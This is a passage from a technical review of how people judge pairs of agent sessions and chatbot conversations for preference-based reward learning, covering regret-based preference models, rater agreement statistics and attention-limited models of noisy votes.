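Suppose a van loses 1 point per move and is five moves from its destination, so the start has a value of −5. In segment A, it drives two moves towards the destination. In segment B, it drives two moves away. Both segments score −2 points, so the partial-return model predicts an even split. Segment A ends three moves from the destination and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. Segment B ends seven moves away and has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret model predicts that people will choose A 98% of the time.

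The models can also disagree when the starting points differ. Knox and colleagues describe one car speeding towards a brick wall it hasn't yet hit, and another that escapes a likely crash with only a scrape. The partial-return model ranks the first car higher because only the second has lost any reward. The regret model ranks the second higher because it did as well as it could from a bad start, while the first drove from safety into danger.

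If actions have predictable results, the models agree on two segments that start in the same state and run to the end of the task, because the value of the start is the same for both and no reward remains after the end. Comparing two complete attempts at one task therefore doesn't raise the question of whether raters allow for a difficult start, but comparing the fruit and tissue-roll sessions does.

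### How much allowance did people make?

Knox and colleagues tested which model described people better, using participants recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The task was a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. A van gained 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep and usually lost 1 per move. Participants learned the rules, played the game, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three moves long.

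The researchers collected data from 143 people. They dropped those who did badly on a test of the rules or who ever preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each model's predictions of these preferences by the average of −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose. Lower scores are better. The last column converts each score back into a typical probability, the geometric mean of P.

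| Model | Average score | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start, reward and end | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret did better than partial return, but neither model predicted individual choices well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagreed, so the difference between the models might be smaller on ordinary pairs. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues did, improved neither model.

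The researchers estimated from the data how much weight people gave to the value of a segment's start, the reward collected and the value of its end (last row of the table). With the weight on reward set to 1, the end had a weight of 0.94 and the start −0.53. Regret implies weights of 1 for the end and −1 for the start, while partial return implies 0 for both. People took almost full account of where a segment led, but adjusted for where it began only about half as much as regret implies.

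If raters made the same half-allowance for the fruit task, agent B's advantage from its easier task would shrink from 2 to about 1. The remaining advantage would offset agent A's better conduct, and the raters would split evenly. This is only an illustration, because Knox and colleagues' participants knew the exact rewards and usually watched three moves. A Playhouse rater would first have to work out how well any agent could have done with the fruit.

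### Good decisions and good luck

When actions have uncertain results, a good decision can turn out badly. Winning the lottery is a good outcome, but buying the ticket may still have been a poor decision. Knox and colleagues' general version of regret therefore compares the expected result of each action with the expected result of the best one, and adds up the shortfalls. Later papers, including one by several of the same researchers, studied two models that judge by outcomes but also count what the agent can expect to gain after the segment ends:

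| Model | What people compare | Allowance for a hard start? | Does luck count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Reward collected | No | Yes |
| Bootstrapped return | Reward collected plus expected future reward | No | Yes |
| Change in expected return | The same total, minus the value of the start | Yes | Yes |
| Regret | The expected shortfall of each decision | Yes | No |

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether the wording of a question could change which preference model people followed. In one experiment, they added tunnels that sent the delivery game's van to a random exit. Entering a tunnel was a good decision if the van was far from its destination and a bad one if it was close, regardless of where the van came out.

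Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" didn't significantly move answers towards regret. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" did, although the researchers had meant it to draw attention to outcomes. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

Training worked better than rewording. In the game without tunnels, people trained to calculate partial return or regret followed the model they had learned much more closely than untrained people. When they moved to a new game, those trained in partial return still followed it more closely, but training in regret no longer made a difference. The researchers suspected that calculating regret had tired people out, and noted that untrained people already followed regret fairly closely.

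Both segments in each pair began in the same state, so these experiments can't show whether a different question or training would make raters allow more for a hard start.

### What raters believe about the agent

To judge regret, a rater has to know the best available action, and raters may be wrong about that. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants a robot to reach some treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers that it move left. A learning algorithm that assumes preferences are based on regret, and has an accurate model of the grid, will infer that the person values the left edge for its own sake.

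Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped-return model avoids this by estimating the person's expectations separately from their goals. But it doesn't adjust for the starting point at all, while the participants in Knox and colleagues' study made about half of the full adjustment. When Knox and colleagues tested a similar model, it was no better than the regret model for learning rewards from people's choices.

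Raters may also expect less than the best from an agent. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to compare pairs of driving videos in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it crash, and others saw neither (46 people per group after exclusions). Those who had seen the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from the group that saw neither.

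In a long session, the agent's earlier behaviour could have a similar effect. A rater who has just watched an agent knock over a tower may see its next quick movement as reckless, but accept the same movement from an agent that has made no mistakes. If so, identical moments in two sessions could get different verdicts.

### From moves to conversations

Most preference training for language models treats a whole answer as a single decision, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that this largely removes the difference between the partial return and regret models of preference. The difference returns when raters judge several turns or an unfinished piece of reasoning. In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the model could have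 done instead. *SP3O* (2026) falls between partial return and regret, counting expected future reward without all of regret's assumptions.

Kim and colleagues' method improved results on mathematics tests and on datasets of human preferences. This is evidence that regret is useful for training, but a method can train models well without describing how raters reach their verdicts. Conversations still have no counterpart to the delivery game, in which the researchers knew the value of every starting point and could measure how much people allowed for it.

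## How reliable are verdicts on whole conversations and agent runs?

Since at least 2019, chatbot researchers have asked people to compare finished conversations, even ones with different human partners and different subjects. Some of their experiments measure sensitivity, which is how well a method tells two systems apart. Others measure agreement, which is how often raters give the same verdict on the same material. With enough votes, a method can be sensitive even if its raters often disagree.

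### Comparing finished conversations

*ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) set out a procedure that other chatbot researchers adopted. A rater sees two conversation logs side by side and must choose one of the two chatbots, with no ties allowed. The chatbots' lines are in colour and their partners' lines are in grey, because the rater should judge only the chatbots. In one set of logs, each speaker played a made-up persona, with facts such as being left-handed, and the two got to know each other over six to eight turns. These conversations shared a purpose but little content, so they were less alike than two summaries of one post and more alike than two Playhouse sessions.

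Li and colleagues tested 13 wordings of the question. For each of two tasks, they handpicked one pair of conversations, one featuring a human speaker and the other a weak, repetitive chatbot, and collected about 20 answers to each wording. They then kept the wordings that produced the most agreement among raters. When the question made raters call one speaker interesting and the other boring, 86.7% gave the most popular answer, compared with 69.6% when it asked which speaker was more boring.

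Those percentages overstate how much raters agree, because the more popular of two answers always gets at least half the votes. If 20 raters chose by tossing a coin, it would still get about 59% on average. Two raters picked at random would agree about three times in four on the better wording, and little more than half the time on the worse one. The researchers also chose pairs in which the person should clearly win, so raters would probably agree less about two good chatbots.

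In their main experiments, Li and colleagues showed each pair of conversations to only one rater. They found that the resulting variety made their results more robust, but it also meant they could not measure how often raters agreed on the same pair. When asked whom they would rather talk to for a long time, raters chose the human over the weakest chatbot 67% of the time. The other third of the votes could reflect raters' mistakes, differences in taste, or conversations in which the chatbot really was better company.

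The votes put seven chatbots and the human speakers in a consistent order, with none of the circular preferences that Kivetz and Simonson found among health clubs. On the second task, in which speakers discussed a Wikipedia topic, the votes formed a small loop. The human speakers beat chatbot A 62% of the time, A beat chatbot B 52% of the time, and B beat the human speakers 52% of the time. The loop could be due to chance, because both 52% results are so close to even.

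Li and colleagues also tried "self-chats", in which one model writes both sides of the conversation. This removes differences between human partners, and it made the comparisons more sensitive. Scores collected by earlier researchers showed significant differences in how engaging the speakers were in five of nine pairings. Comparing conversations with people showed significant differences in three of the nine, and comparing self-chats showed them in all nine. But removing the partner also changed what the raters were judging. One chatbot that ranked in the middle when it talked to people came last in self-chats, because its conversations with itself quickly fell apart.

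### Choosing a reply or choosing a conversation

The nearest thing to a direct test of the apples-and-oranges problem came from Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. They compared five ways of judging chatbots:

1. The rater talks to a chatbot and chooses between two possible replies at every turn, one from each model. The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation.
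2. The rater reads two finished conversations between chatbots and people, and chooses one chatbot, as in ACUTE-Eval.
3. The rater does the same with two self-chats.
4. The rater talks to one chatbot and marks whether each reply is good.
5. The same rater scores the chatbot from 1 to 5 at the end.

In the first method, the rater sees two replies to the same conversation at every turn. In the second, the conversations can differ from the start. Each conversation with a person had six messages per side.

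The models came from *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020). Smith and colleagues compared the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot with three alternatives: the same model without a minimum reply length, a much smaller version, and a version trained on Reddit posts but not on the later dialogue data. All four are far weaker than current chatbots, but we can still learn something about the methods from the results.

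The researchers expected BlenderBot to be better than each alternative, so they treated a higher win rate for BlenderBot as a sign that a method was more sensitive. The table gives BlenderBot's win rates when raters judged which chatbot or reply they would prefer in a long conversation. For the two methods in which raters judged one chatbot at a time, the researchers calculated how often BlenderBot's results would beat the alternative's.

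| Method | Against shorter replies | Against the smaller model | Against the Reddit-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of reply, each turn counted separately | 67% | 52% | 82% |
| Choice of reply, majority of turns | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Choice between conversations with people | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Choice between self-chats | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Marks for each reply | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Score at the end | 58% | 60% | 71% |

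Smith and colleagues found that no method was best in every case. They concluded that comparing whole conversations works best for differences that emerge only over several turns, such as a chatbot's average reply length. It can also expose a chatbot that repeats or contradicts itself, which a rater can't see in a single reply. They recommended choosing between individual replies when one model's replies clearly make more sense than the other's.

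The second recommendation has stronger support. In the comparison with shorter replies, whole conversations did only slightly better than the majority of turns on the question in the table, and the two methods were within two points on how human and how interesting the chatbots seemed. In the comparison with the Reddit-only model, choosing replies did much better. When raters judged which chatbot seemed more human, the majority of turns favoured BlenderBot 93% of the time, compared with 54% for whole conversations.

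Taking the majority helps the turn-by-turn method by combining five choices into one verdict. If each choice favoured BlenderBot 67% of the time and the choices were independent, the majority would favour it about 80% of the time. It is fairer to compare a single choice between replies with a single choice between conversations. On that basis, choices between conversations favoured BlenderBot more often in the reply-length test (77% against 67%), but choices between replies still favoured it more often against the Reddit-only model (82% against 70%).

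The researchers also excluded the first turn because the methods were better at distinguishing the models without it. On that turn, BlenderBot beat its smaller version only 26% of the time, apparently because the larger model was less likely to open with "Hi" or "Hello".

Comparing single replies may have worked much better in the test against the Reddit-only model because the replies shared a starting point, but the experiment changed other things too. Raters who chose between replies were taking part in the conversation, while those who compared whole conversations were reading other people's. Smith and colleagues suspected that a nonsensical reply is more obvious to the person who receives it. Raters choosing between replies also had less to read for each choice. The common starting point gave single-reply comparisons no advantage against the smaller model, where the whole-conversation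 methods did slightly better.

Smith and colleagues did not report how often two raters agreed. They found that marks and scores for single chatbots depended heavily on the day of collection, so they had to test all four models at the same time.

### Longer conversations

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, compared evaluation methods on conversations about two and a half times as long. Students held 400 conversations, averaging 30 messages each, with four chatbots. Other people then judged eight qualities, such as consistency and relevance, by scoring each turn, scoring the whole conversation or comparing two conversations. With six pairs of chatbots and eight qualities, each method could be used to look for 48 differences.

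With 32 conversations per chatbot and 48 tests per method, comparing conversations produced six statistically significant differences, scoring whole conversations produced 18, and scoring every turn produced 26. If the chatbots were identical, about two of the 48 tests would come out significant by chance. Raters took a median of about 2.5 minutes per conversation to score every turn for one quality, so scoring all eight qualities this way took 19.9 minutes. They took 2.8 minutes to score a whole conversation on all eight, and 4.4 minutes per conversation to compare conversations.

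This reverses much of what Li and colleagues had found. The longer conversations may have made comparison harder, but the chatbots, questions and raters also differed. Raters did agree more about which of two conversations was better overall than about how to score each whole conversation for overall quality. For most other qualities, agreement was similar with both methods.

Finch and colleagues explained that they didn't compare single turns because a controlled comparison needs two turns with identical histories, which their recorded conversations didn't have. Smith and colleagues could make such comparisons only because both models replied within one live conversation.

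### How much agreement would chance produce?

Agreement figures are easy to misread, because raters sometimes agree by luck. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that can also handle ranks and scores. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. For *CodingVBench* (2026), three people judged whether videos made by running AI-written code met a request. Pairs of raters agreed on 92% to 96% of the videos, but kappa was only 0.34 to 0.42. Most of the videos passed, so raters who approved nearly everything would have agreed most of the time.

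*Benchmarking Coding Agents for Interactive World Modeling from Embodied Videos* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent figure for comparisons of agents' work. A coding agent watched a video of a person or robot handling objects, then wrote a program that simulated the scene and had a robot repeat the task. Raters saw the original video and two simulations, and chose the more faithful simulation. They could also call the two equivalent or say both were poor, and the researchers counted either answer as a tie.

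Three raters judged each of 81 pairs, and all three agreed on 31 of them, or 38%. Of the 243 judgements, 79 favoured the simulation labelled A, 82 favoured B and 82 were ties. If raters had answered at random in those proportions, all three would have agreed on about 11% of pairs. They did much better than chance but still disagreed on most pairs, even though both agents had the same task and raters could check the original video. Even if two of the three raters agreed on each of the other 50 pairs, kappa would be only about 0.38.

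Tang and colleagues also showed each of their 12 raters one pair a second time without telling them. Eight gave the same answer both times, compared with about four expected by chance. This suggests that some of the disagreement came from individual raters being inconsistent and not only from differences in taste, although 12 repeats are too few for a precise estimate. Of the 82 ties, 68 were "both poor" answers, so many pairs may have been hard to judge because neither simulation was good.

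### Agreement elsewhere

Other recent agreement figures range from chance level to nearly perfect, and some come from people choosing between options made for one purpose. *AttuneBench* (2026) tests chatbots' emotional intelligence and includes people's preferences within the same conversation. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) had people re-judge pairs from an existing preference dataset. Raters for *MSBench* (2026) compared videos that AI systems generated from scripts, and web developers compared AI-written web pages for *ComUICoder* (2026). The *CodingVBench* raters also chose between videos made with code and videos from an ordinary video generator.

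In *Graph2Counsel* (2026), experts ranked whole counselling sessions from different datasets. Two other studies evaluated whether single agent runs succeeded, without comparing runs. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer, and *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) covers agents that operate a phone.

| Study | What raters judged | Agreement before correction | Kappa or alpha |
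|---|---|---|---|
| *AttuneBench* | Preference within one conversation | 49% to 63% between two raters | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| *Tracing How Annotators Think* | Preference between chatbot replies | 59% with the original label | 0.25 |
| *MSBench* | Preference between generated videos | 63% between two raters | 0.36 |
| Tang and colleagues | More faithful simulation | 38% among all three raters | At most 0.38 |
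| *CodingVBench* | Code-made or generated video | Not given | 0.54 to 0.59 |
| *Graph2Counsel* | Ranking of counselling sessions | Not given | About 0.70 for most qualities |
| *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* | Success or failure of a phone task | 88% between two raters | About 0.77 |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Completion of a computer task | 89% to 99% between two raters | 0.77 to 0.88 |
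| *ComUICoder* | Better web page | Not given | 0.88 |

The kappa for phone tasks is an estimate based on the raw agreement and the near-even split between successes and failures. Raw figures in different rows aren't always comparable. The 63% for *MSBench* counts agreement between two raters, while the 38% for Tang and colleagues counts only the pairs on which all three raters agreed. After the correction, the difference between the two studies may be small.

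People agreed well about whether an agent had finished its task. For the computer tasks, they had a written list of requirements to check. Raters could probably also agree that the tower had only three objects and that the agent brought the correct cushion. But two raters who agree on all of this may still disagree about which session was better.

Raters can disagree even when they judge the same conversation or task. Two of the *AttuneBench* raters agreed less than half the time, about as often as coin tosses would. But the counselling experts agreed fairly well about whole sessions. They had specific qualities to judge, such as the counsellor's competence, and some datasets may have been much better than others.

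Agreement between raters can depend more on the question they answer than on how much material they judge. In *FACE*, Joko and Hasibi (2025) collected scores for 467 conversations between people and systems that recommend things such as films. Raters agreed almost as much on the overall impression of a conversation (alpha 0.57) as on whether a single reply was relevant (0.61). Alpha was only 0.38 for whether a reply was interesting and 0.23 for whether the system tried to interest the user in something new. In an older dataset with the same questions, alpha for the overall impression was only 0.32.

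Even experts can disagree about a small piece of a coding agent's work. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted 60 AI-written comments on code into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise. Each pair of experts agreed on 48% to 75% of the comments. For *SWE-chat* (2026), two people separately rated how successful coding sessions were, then discussed all their disagreements to agree on a final rating.

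A fixed rating procedure can raise agreement. The raters for *InterMT* (2025) scored individual turns of conversations containing text and images, then the whole conversation, before giving a preference. This raised agreement by five to ten percentage points.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied how dissimilar two options were while keeping the gap in quality the same. Such an experiment may exist elsewhere, but these agreement figures can't isolate the effect of dissimilarity, because agreement also depends on the quality gap. In the benchmark *HandWorldBench* (2026), for example, automatic scores for how coherent generated videos were over time matched people's choices 73.7% of the time when the scores were close and 88.9% when they were further apart.

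Under the Bradley-Terry model, two raters who share the same utilities and choose independently agree 61% of the time when one option's utility is higher by 1, 79% when it is higher by 2 and 91% when it is higher by 3. Low agreement about two sessions could therefore mean that they are almost equally good, or that they are too different to compare easily. In He and Natenzon's formula, doubling the distance between two options (how different they are) has the same effect as halving the gap in their utilities.

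High agreement wouldn't settle the matter either, because raters may all be relying on the same shared feature.

An experiment could separate the gap from dissimilarity, but keeping the gap fixed is awkward, because researchers would first have to know how much a good tower is worth compared with a good cushion errand. They could avoid this by using a good and a bad session of each task and having raters compare each good session with both bad ones. Suppose that the tower sessions have utilities of 4 and 2, and the cushion sessions have utilities of 3 and 1:

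| Comparison | Gap | Bradley-Terry prediction | Prediction if different tasks double the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good tower, bad tower | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Good cushion, bad cushion | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Good tower, bad cushion | 3 | 95% | 82% |
| Good cushion, bad tower | 1 | 73% | 62% |

The average gap is 2 for both the first two rows and the last two. These averages would stay the same if every tower session were worth more or less, because the change would widen one mixed gap and narrow the other by the same amount. Researchers could convert each percentage p into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which equal the gap under Bradley-Terry. If the average log-odds were lower for the mixed pairs, as in the last column, the difference in tasks would have made raters less consistent.

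The researchers would again need repeated judgements from each rater, because differences in taste would also lower the mixed pairs' average in pooled votes.

The materials could resemble those of *AgentHorizon* (2026), a benchmark for AI judges of long computer tasks. For the benchmark, people designed pairs of slightly different tasks and recorded themselves doing both. A recording of one task counts as a failure at the other, for instance because it shows a misunderstanding or a harmful side effect. Each instruction therefore has a good and a bad recording, which researchers could pair with recordings of unrelated tasks.

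## What does a reward model learn when some comparisons are harder than others?

Suppose 100 raters compare a tower session with a cushion session and split 50–50. The sessions may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that is hard to notice, so most raters guess. The Bradley-Terry model allows only the first explanation, because it predicts an even split only when the utilities are equal.

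The same problem affects votes that aren't evenly split. In an example from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a rater's accuracy on a pair falls from 90% to 75% whether the noise doubles or the gap in utility halves.

### Attention as a multiplier

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, calls the two cases "hard because close" and "hard because hidden". Xing's model works with the log-odds of a choice, which are 0 when its probability is 50%, about 0.4 when it is 60% and about 2 when it is 88%:

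log-odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (U(A) − U(B))

U is an option's utility to a rater who has taken in everything relevant. The attention multiplier is zero or more, and the lower it is, the less the gap in U affects the vote. The default covers anything that favours one option regardless of its merit, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format. With a default of 0 and an attention multiplier of 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model.

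Xing starts from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of learning more. The more effort the information takes to get, the lower the multiplier. The theory motivates the formula but doesn't prove that votes follow it.

A 60% vote for A has many possible explanations under this formula, including these three:

| Default | Attention | True gap, U(A) − U(B) | Log-odds |
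|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.4 |

In the first row, A is slightly better. In the second, A is far better, but raters mostly miss the difference. In the third, A is worse, but raters prefer it because of its format.

Xing is concerned with answers that have subtle faults, such as a fluent answer that misleads. Xing doesn't extend the attention term to dissimilar episodes. That extension is an inference, and it assumes that raters notice less of the true gap when two sessions have little in common. The formula from He and Natenzon divides the gap by a distance, which works like a low multiplier. Si also describes an earlier model by Natenzon, in which people get more precise information about a difference in utility when the options are easier to compare. But these are models of choice in general, and neither gives a multiplier for comparing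 a tower with a cushion.

### Can any set of scores fit the votes?

Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds for each pair equal the difference between the two items' scores. If the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 2 for B over C, they must therefore be 2.4 for A over C. The log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A must sum to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once.

Xing proves that this test also works in reverse. If every loop sums to zero, some set of scores reproduces the votes exactly, and that set is unique up to adding the same constant to every score. Votes pass the test if there are no defaults and attention is the same for every pair, but they generally fail if attention varies.

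Xing's test is stricter than checking for circular majorities, in which most raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can match the direction of every majority unless the majorities form such a circle. Votes without a circle can still fail Xing's test, because the sizes of the majorities must also be consistent with one another.

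Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the scores are right. If raters consistently give short answers a bonus, that bonus becomes part of each short answer's score, and the votes are still consistent with a single score per answer. The reward model then fits the votes perfectly but ranks a short answer above a better long one whenever the bonus exceeds the difference in quality that raters notice.

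### Correct majorities, wrong ranking

Training a reward model on votes that fail the test still produces scores, and Xing shows that these can rank the options wrongly even when every majority is right. In Xing's example, options A, B and C have true utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. Raters pay far more attention to the difference between B and C than to the other two. The number e sets the overall scale, and the percentages are for e = 0.4:

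| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Log-odds | Raters' choices | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | e | e | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | e/2 | e | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 5e | 5e | 88% | 75% |

The loop sums to e + 5e − e = 5e, so no scores fit all three rows. If the developer collects the same number of votes on each pair, the best-fitting model is the one that gives each option the right total number of wins. When e is small, probabilities are nearly proportional to log-odds, so the log-odds for each option must also have the right total. With C's score set to 0, A's score x and B's score y must satisfy two equations:

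- For A: (x − y) + x = e + e, so 2x − y = 2e.
- For B: (y − x) + y = −e + 5e, so 2y − x = 4e.

The solution is x = 8e/3 and y = 10e/3, which puts B first. The equations are approximate, but Xing reports that the order is the same at e = 0.4. Solving that case exactly gives about 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B.

B comes first because it beats C so clearly. The model treats that easy comparison as evidence of a large gap and A's narrow wins as evidence of small ones. The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer asks raters to compare. Without any votes on B against C, A would score e and the other two would tie at 0.

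The reversal can also happen with numbers that satisfy He and Natenzon's rule for distances. The numbers above break that rule because the distance from A to C is greater than the distances from A to B and from B to C combined. Suppose instead that a tower session has a utility of 3, a good cushion session 2 and a worse cushion session 1. Attention is 1 between the two cushion sessions and 0.1 between the tower and either of them. Raters then choose the tower over the good cushion session 52% of the time and over the worse one 55% of the time, and they choose the good cushion session over the worse one 73% of the time. The fitted model scores the good cushion session 0.18 above the tower.

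With these utilities, the order reverses once comparing across tasks is a little over four times as hard as comparing within one. We don't know whether the gap in difficulty is that large in real sessions. If it is, a developer who mixed both kinds of comparison could train an agent to prefer the task on which raters can easily tell good attempts from bad ones.

### Why more votes don't repair this

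The percentages in Xing's example are exact, as if the developer had unlimited votes. With a limited number, collecting more votes would only bring the fitted scores closer to the wrong ranking.

A developer who ignores the scores and looks only at the votes on A against B, which favour A, still can't tell how much better A is, or even rule out a default that favours it. Xing proves that for any utilities, some set of defaults reproduces the votes exactly. If there are no defaults, any utilities that agree with the direction of each majority can still reproduce them exactly with the right multipliers. A larger reward model doesn't help, because all of these explanations fit the votes equally well. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly note in their survey that researchers can't estimate even one overall number for a rater's precision unless they already know the rewards for some calibration questions.

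Finding the direction can also take a great many votes. Suppose that there is no default, the attention is known, and the developer wants to be wrong about which option is better with a probability of at most α. The number of votes n must then satisfy:

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (attention² × gap²)

For a gap of 1 and an error rate of 5%, this means at least 4 votes at an attention of 1, 324 at 0.1 and 32,400 at 0.01. No number of votes is enough if attention is zero. At an attention of 0.1, raters choose the better option 52.5% of the time. The random error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, so detecting a lead one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many votes.

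Differences that raters can't notice are a problem for software that saves labels by selecting the pairs whose winner is hardest to predict. Under Bradley-Terry, a vote gives the most information about the gap between two interactions' scores when each has a nearly even chance of winning. But if the chances are even because raters can't notice the difference, the vote is random and gives no information about the gap. Xing concludes that choosing questions well can't make up for low attention.

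### Loops in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The data covered 57,477 comparisons between 64 models. Xing dropped ties (31% of the comparisons) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, then kept the largest group of models linked by comparisons. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

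Xing calculated the share of the variation in these votes' log-odds that no set of scores could reproduce. This cyclic share was 4.2%. Some cyclic variation would appear by chance, so Xing simulated 2,000 datasets in which Bradley-Terry was true. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% and was below 3.5% in 95% of the datasets. The real votes therefore fail the loop test by more than chance would explain (p = 0.008).

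The failure is small. In the three-option example, the cyclic share is 31%. On Chatbot Arena, the best single scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or 0.0013 after allowing for chance. The evidence weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and it disappeared when Xing also included pairs with fewer votes.

Uneven attention is only one possible cause. The votes combine many people and prompts, and Si's work on snacks showed how differences in taste can look like differences in difficulty. The cyclic share was highest for coding prompts (8.1%, against 4.5% expected by chance), where answers may be hardest to check, but this result could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Both answers in each contest respond to the same prompt, so the data can't show what happens when the tasks differ.

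### Does a slow answer mean a hard comparison?

Researchers can't distinguish hidden differences from small ones using votes alone, so they have looked for other measurements. Response time is the easiest to collect, because software can record it without extra work from raters.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model in which evidence builds up unevenly until it reaches a threshold for one option. The larger the gap in utility, the faster it builds up. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, then in suitable units:

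U(A) − U(B) = average vote / average response time

Response times are most useful when the choice is obvious. When nearly everyone picks A, the votes barely show whether the gap is large or enormous, but the response times still do. Sawarni and colleagues found that adding response times improved the estimates on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

However, their model treats slow decisions as near ties. If hiding a difference only slows the build-up of evidence, a gap of 2 at an attention of 0.1 produces the same votes and response times as a gap of 0.2 at full attention. We then couldn't use response times, any more than votes, to tell a large difference that raters mostly miss from a small one they fully notice.

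Xing recommends recording response times, based on an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. People slowed down for close pairs, taking an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. Response time contained 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, while a single choice contained 0.0001. But the researchers didn't vary how visible a given gap was, so it's unclear whether hidden differences affect response time differently.

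People may also give up on very hard comparisons. *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2026) shows mathematically that if people can tell in advance how hard a problem is and adjust their effort, they decide quickly when it is very easy or very hard, and slowly in between. A rater who saw no way to weigh a tower against a cushion might answer as fast as one who saw an obvious winner. Gonçalves's 2024 draft proposes paying people one extra cent for choosing a particular option, which in the model changes more choices when the problem is harder. A developer could use such a test to find hard pairs, but shouldn't train a reward model on the resulting votes.

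Results with real response times are mixed. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports that response times improved the choice of the best option in three real datasets and helped most when preferences were strong. In *ResponseRank* (2025), Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues trained reward models on comparisons of chatbot answers, using response times to rank each rater's preferences from strong to weak. The response times didn't help, possibly because raters also had to fill in categories and reasons for each pair.

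Agreement among the four raters of each pair worked better as a measure of strength, adding 3.0 percentage points on a separate test of reward models. But agreement is calculated from the votes, so it can't be used to tell a small difference from one the raters didn't see. The gain shows that a developer can improve a reward model without solving that problem.

Raw response times also need cleaning. In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three people scored each conversation. The median time was 4.1 seconds, but the longest was over 24 hours, presumably because somebody left the page open. The researchers capped each person's longest times and adjusted for individual speed. People tended to take longer on conversations they disagreed about, but times also varied among conversations on which all three agreed.

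### Watching where raters look

In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026), Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues had 30 people make 1,800 choices between pairs of AI-generated images and rate their confidence. The number of times people looked from one image to the other predicted whether they were highly confident 66% of the time, compared with 58% for response time and 55% for always guessing the more common answer. People who were unsure switched more often per second, so the pattern wasn't simply a result of taking longer. The participants could see both images at once, though, which isn't possible with two recordings watched in a row.

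*Tracing How Annotators Think* instead tracked mouse movements as participants uncovered blurred text with the cursor to read 1,000 pairs of chatbot answers. Longer reading times went with lower agreement between raters, while returning to an answer went with higher agreement. People were especially likely to skip the later parts of answers, so they could miss a large difference there. The amount of re-reading showed no link to how similar the two answers were in meaning. This is the most direct evidence here on dissimilarity and attention, but the answers in each pair shared a prompt and re-reading is only one aspect of attention.

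Gaze may also reveal defaults. In the tilted-bar experiment, each extra second looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, about the same as one step in actual quality. We can't tell whether looking changed people's choices or people looked longer at the bar they were already going to choose.

### Letting the noise vary

Another approach is to design the reward model to account for some comparisons being harder than others. This only helps if the developer estimates that difficulty from something other than the votes.

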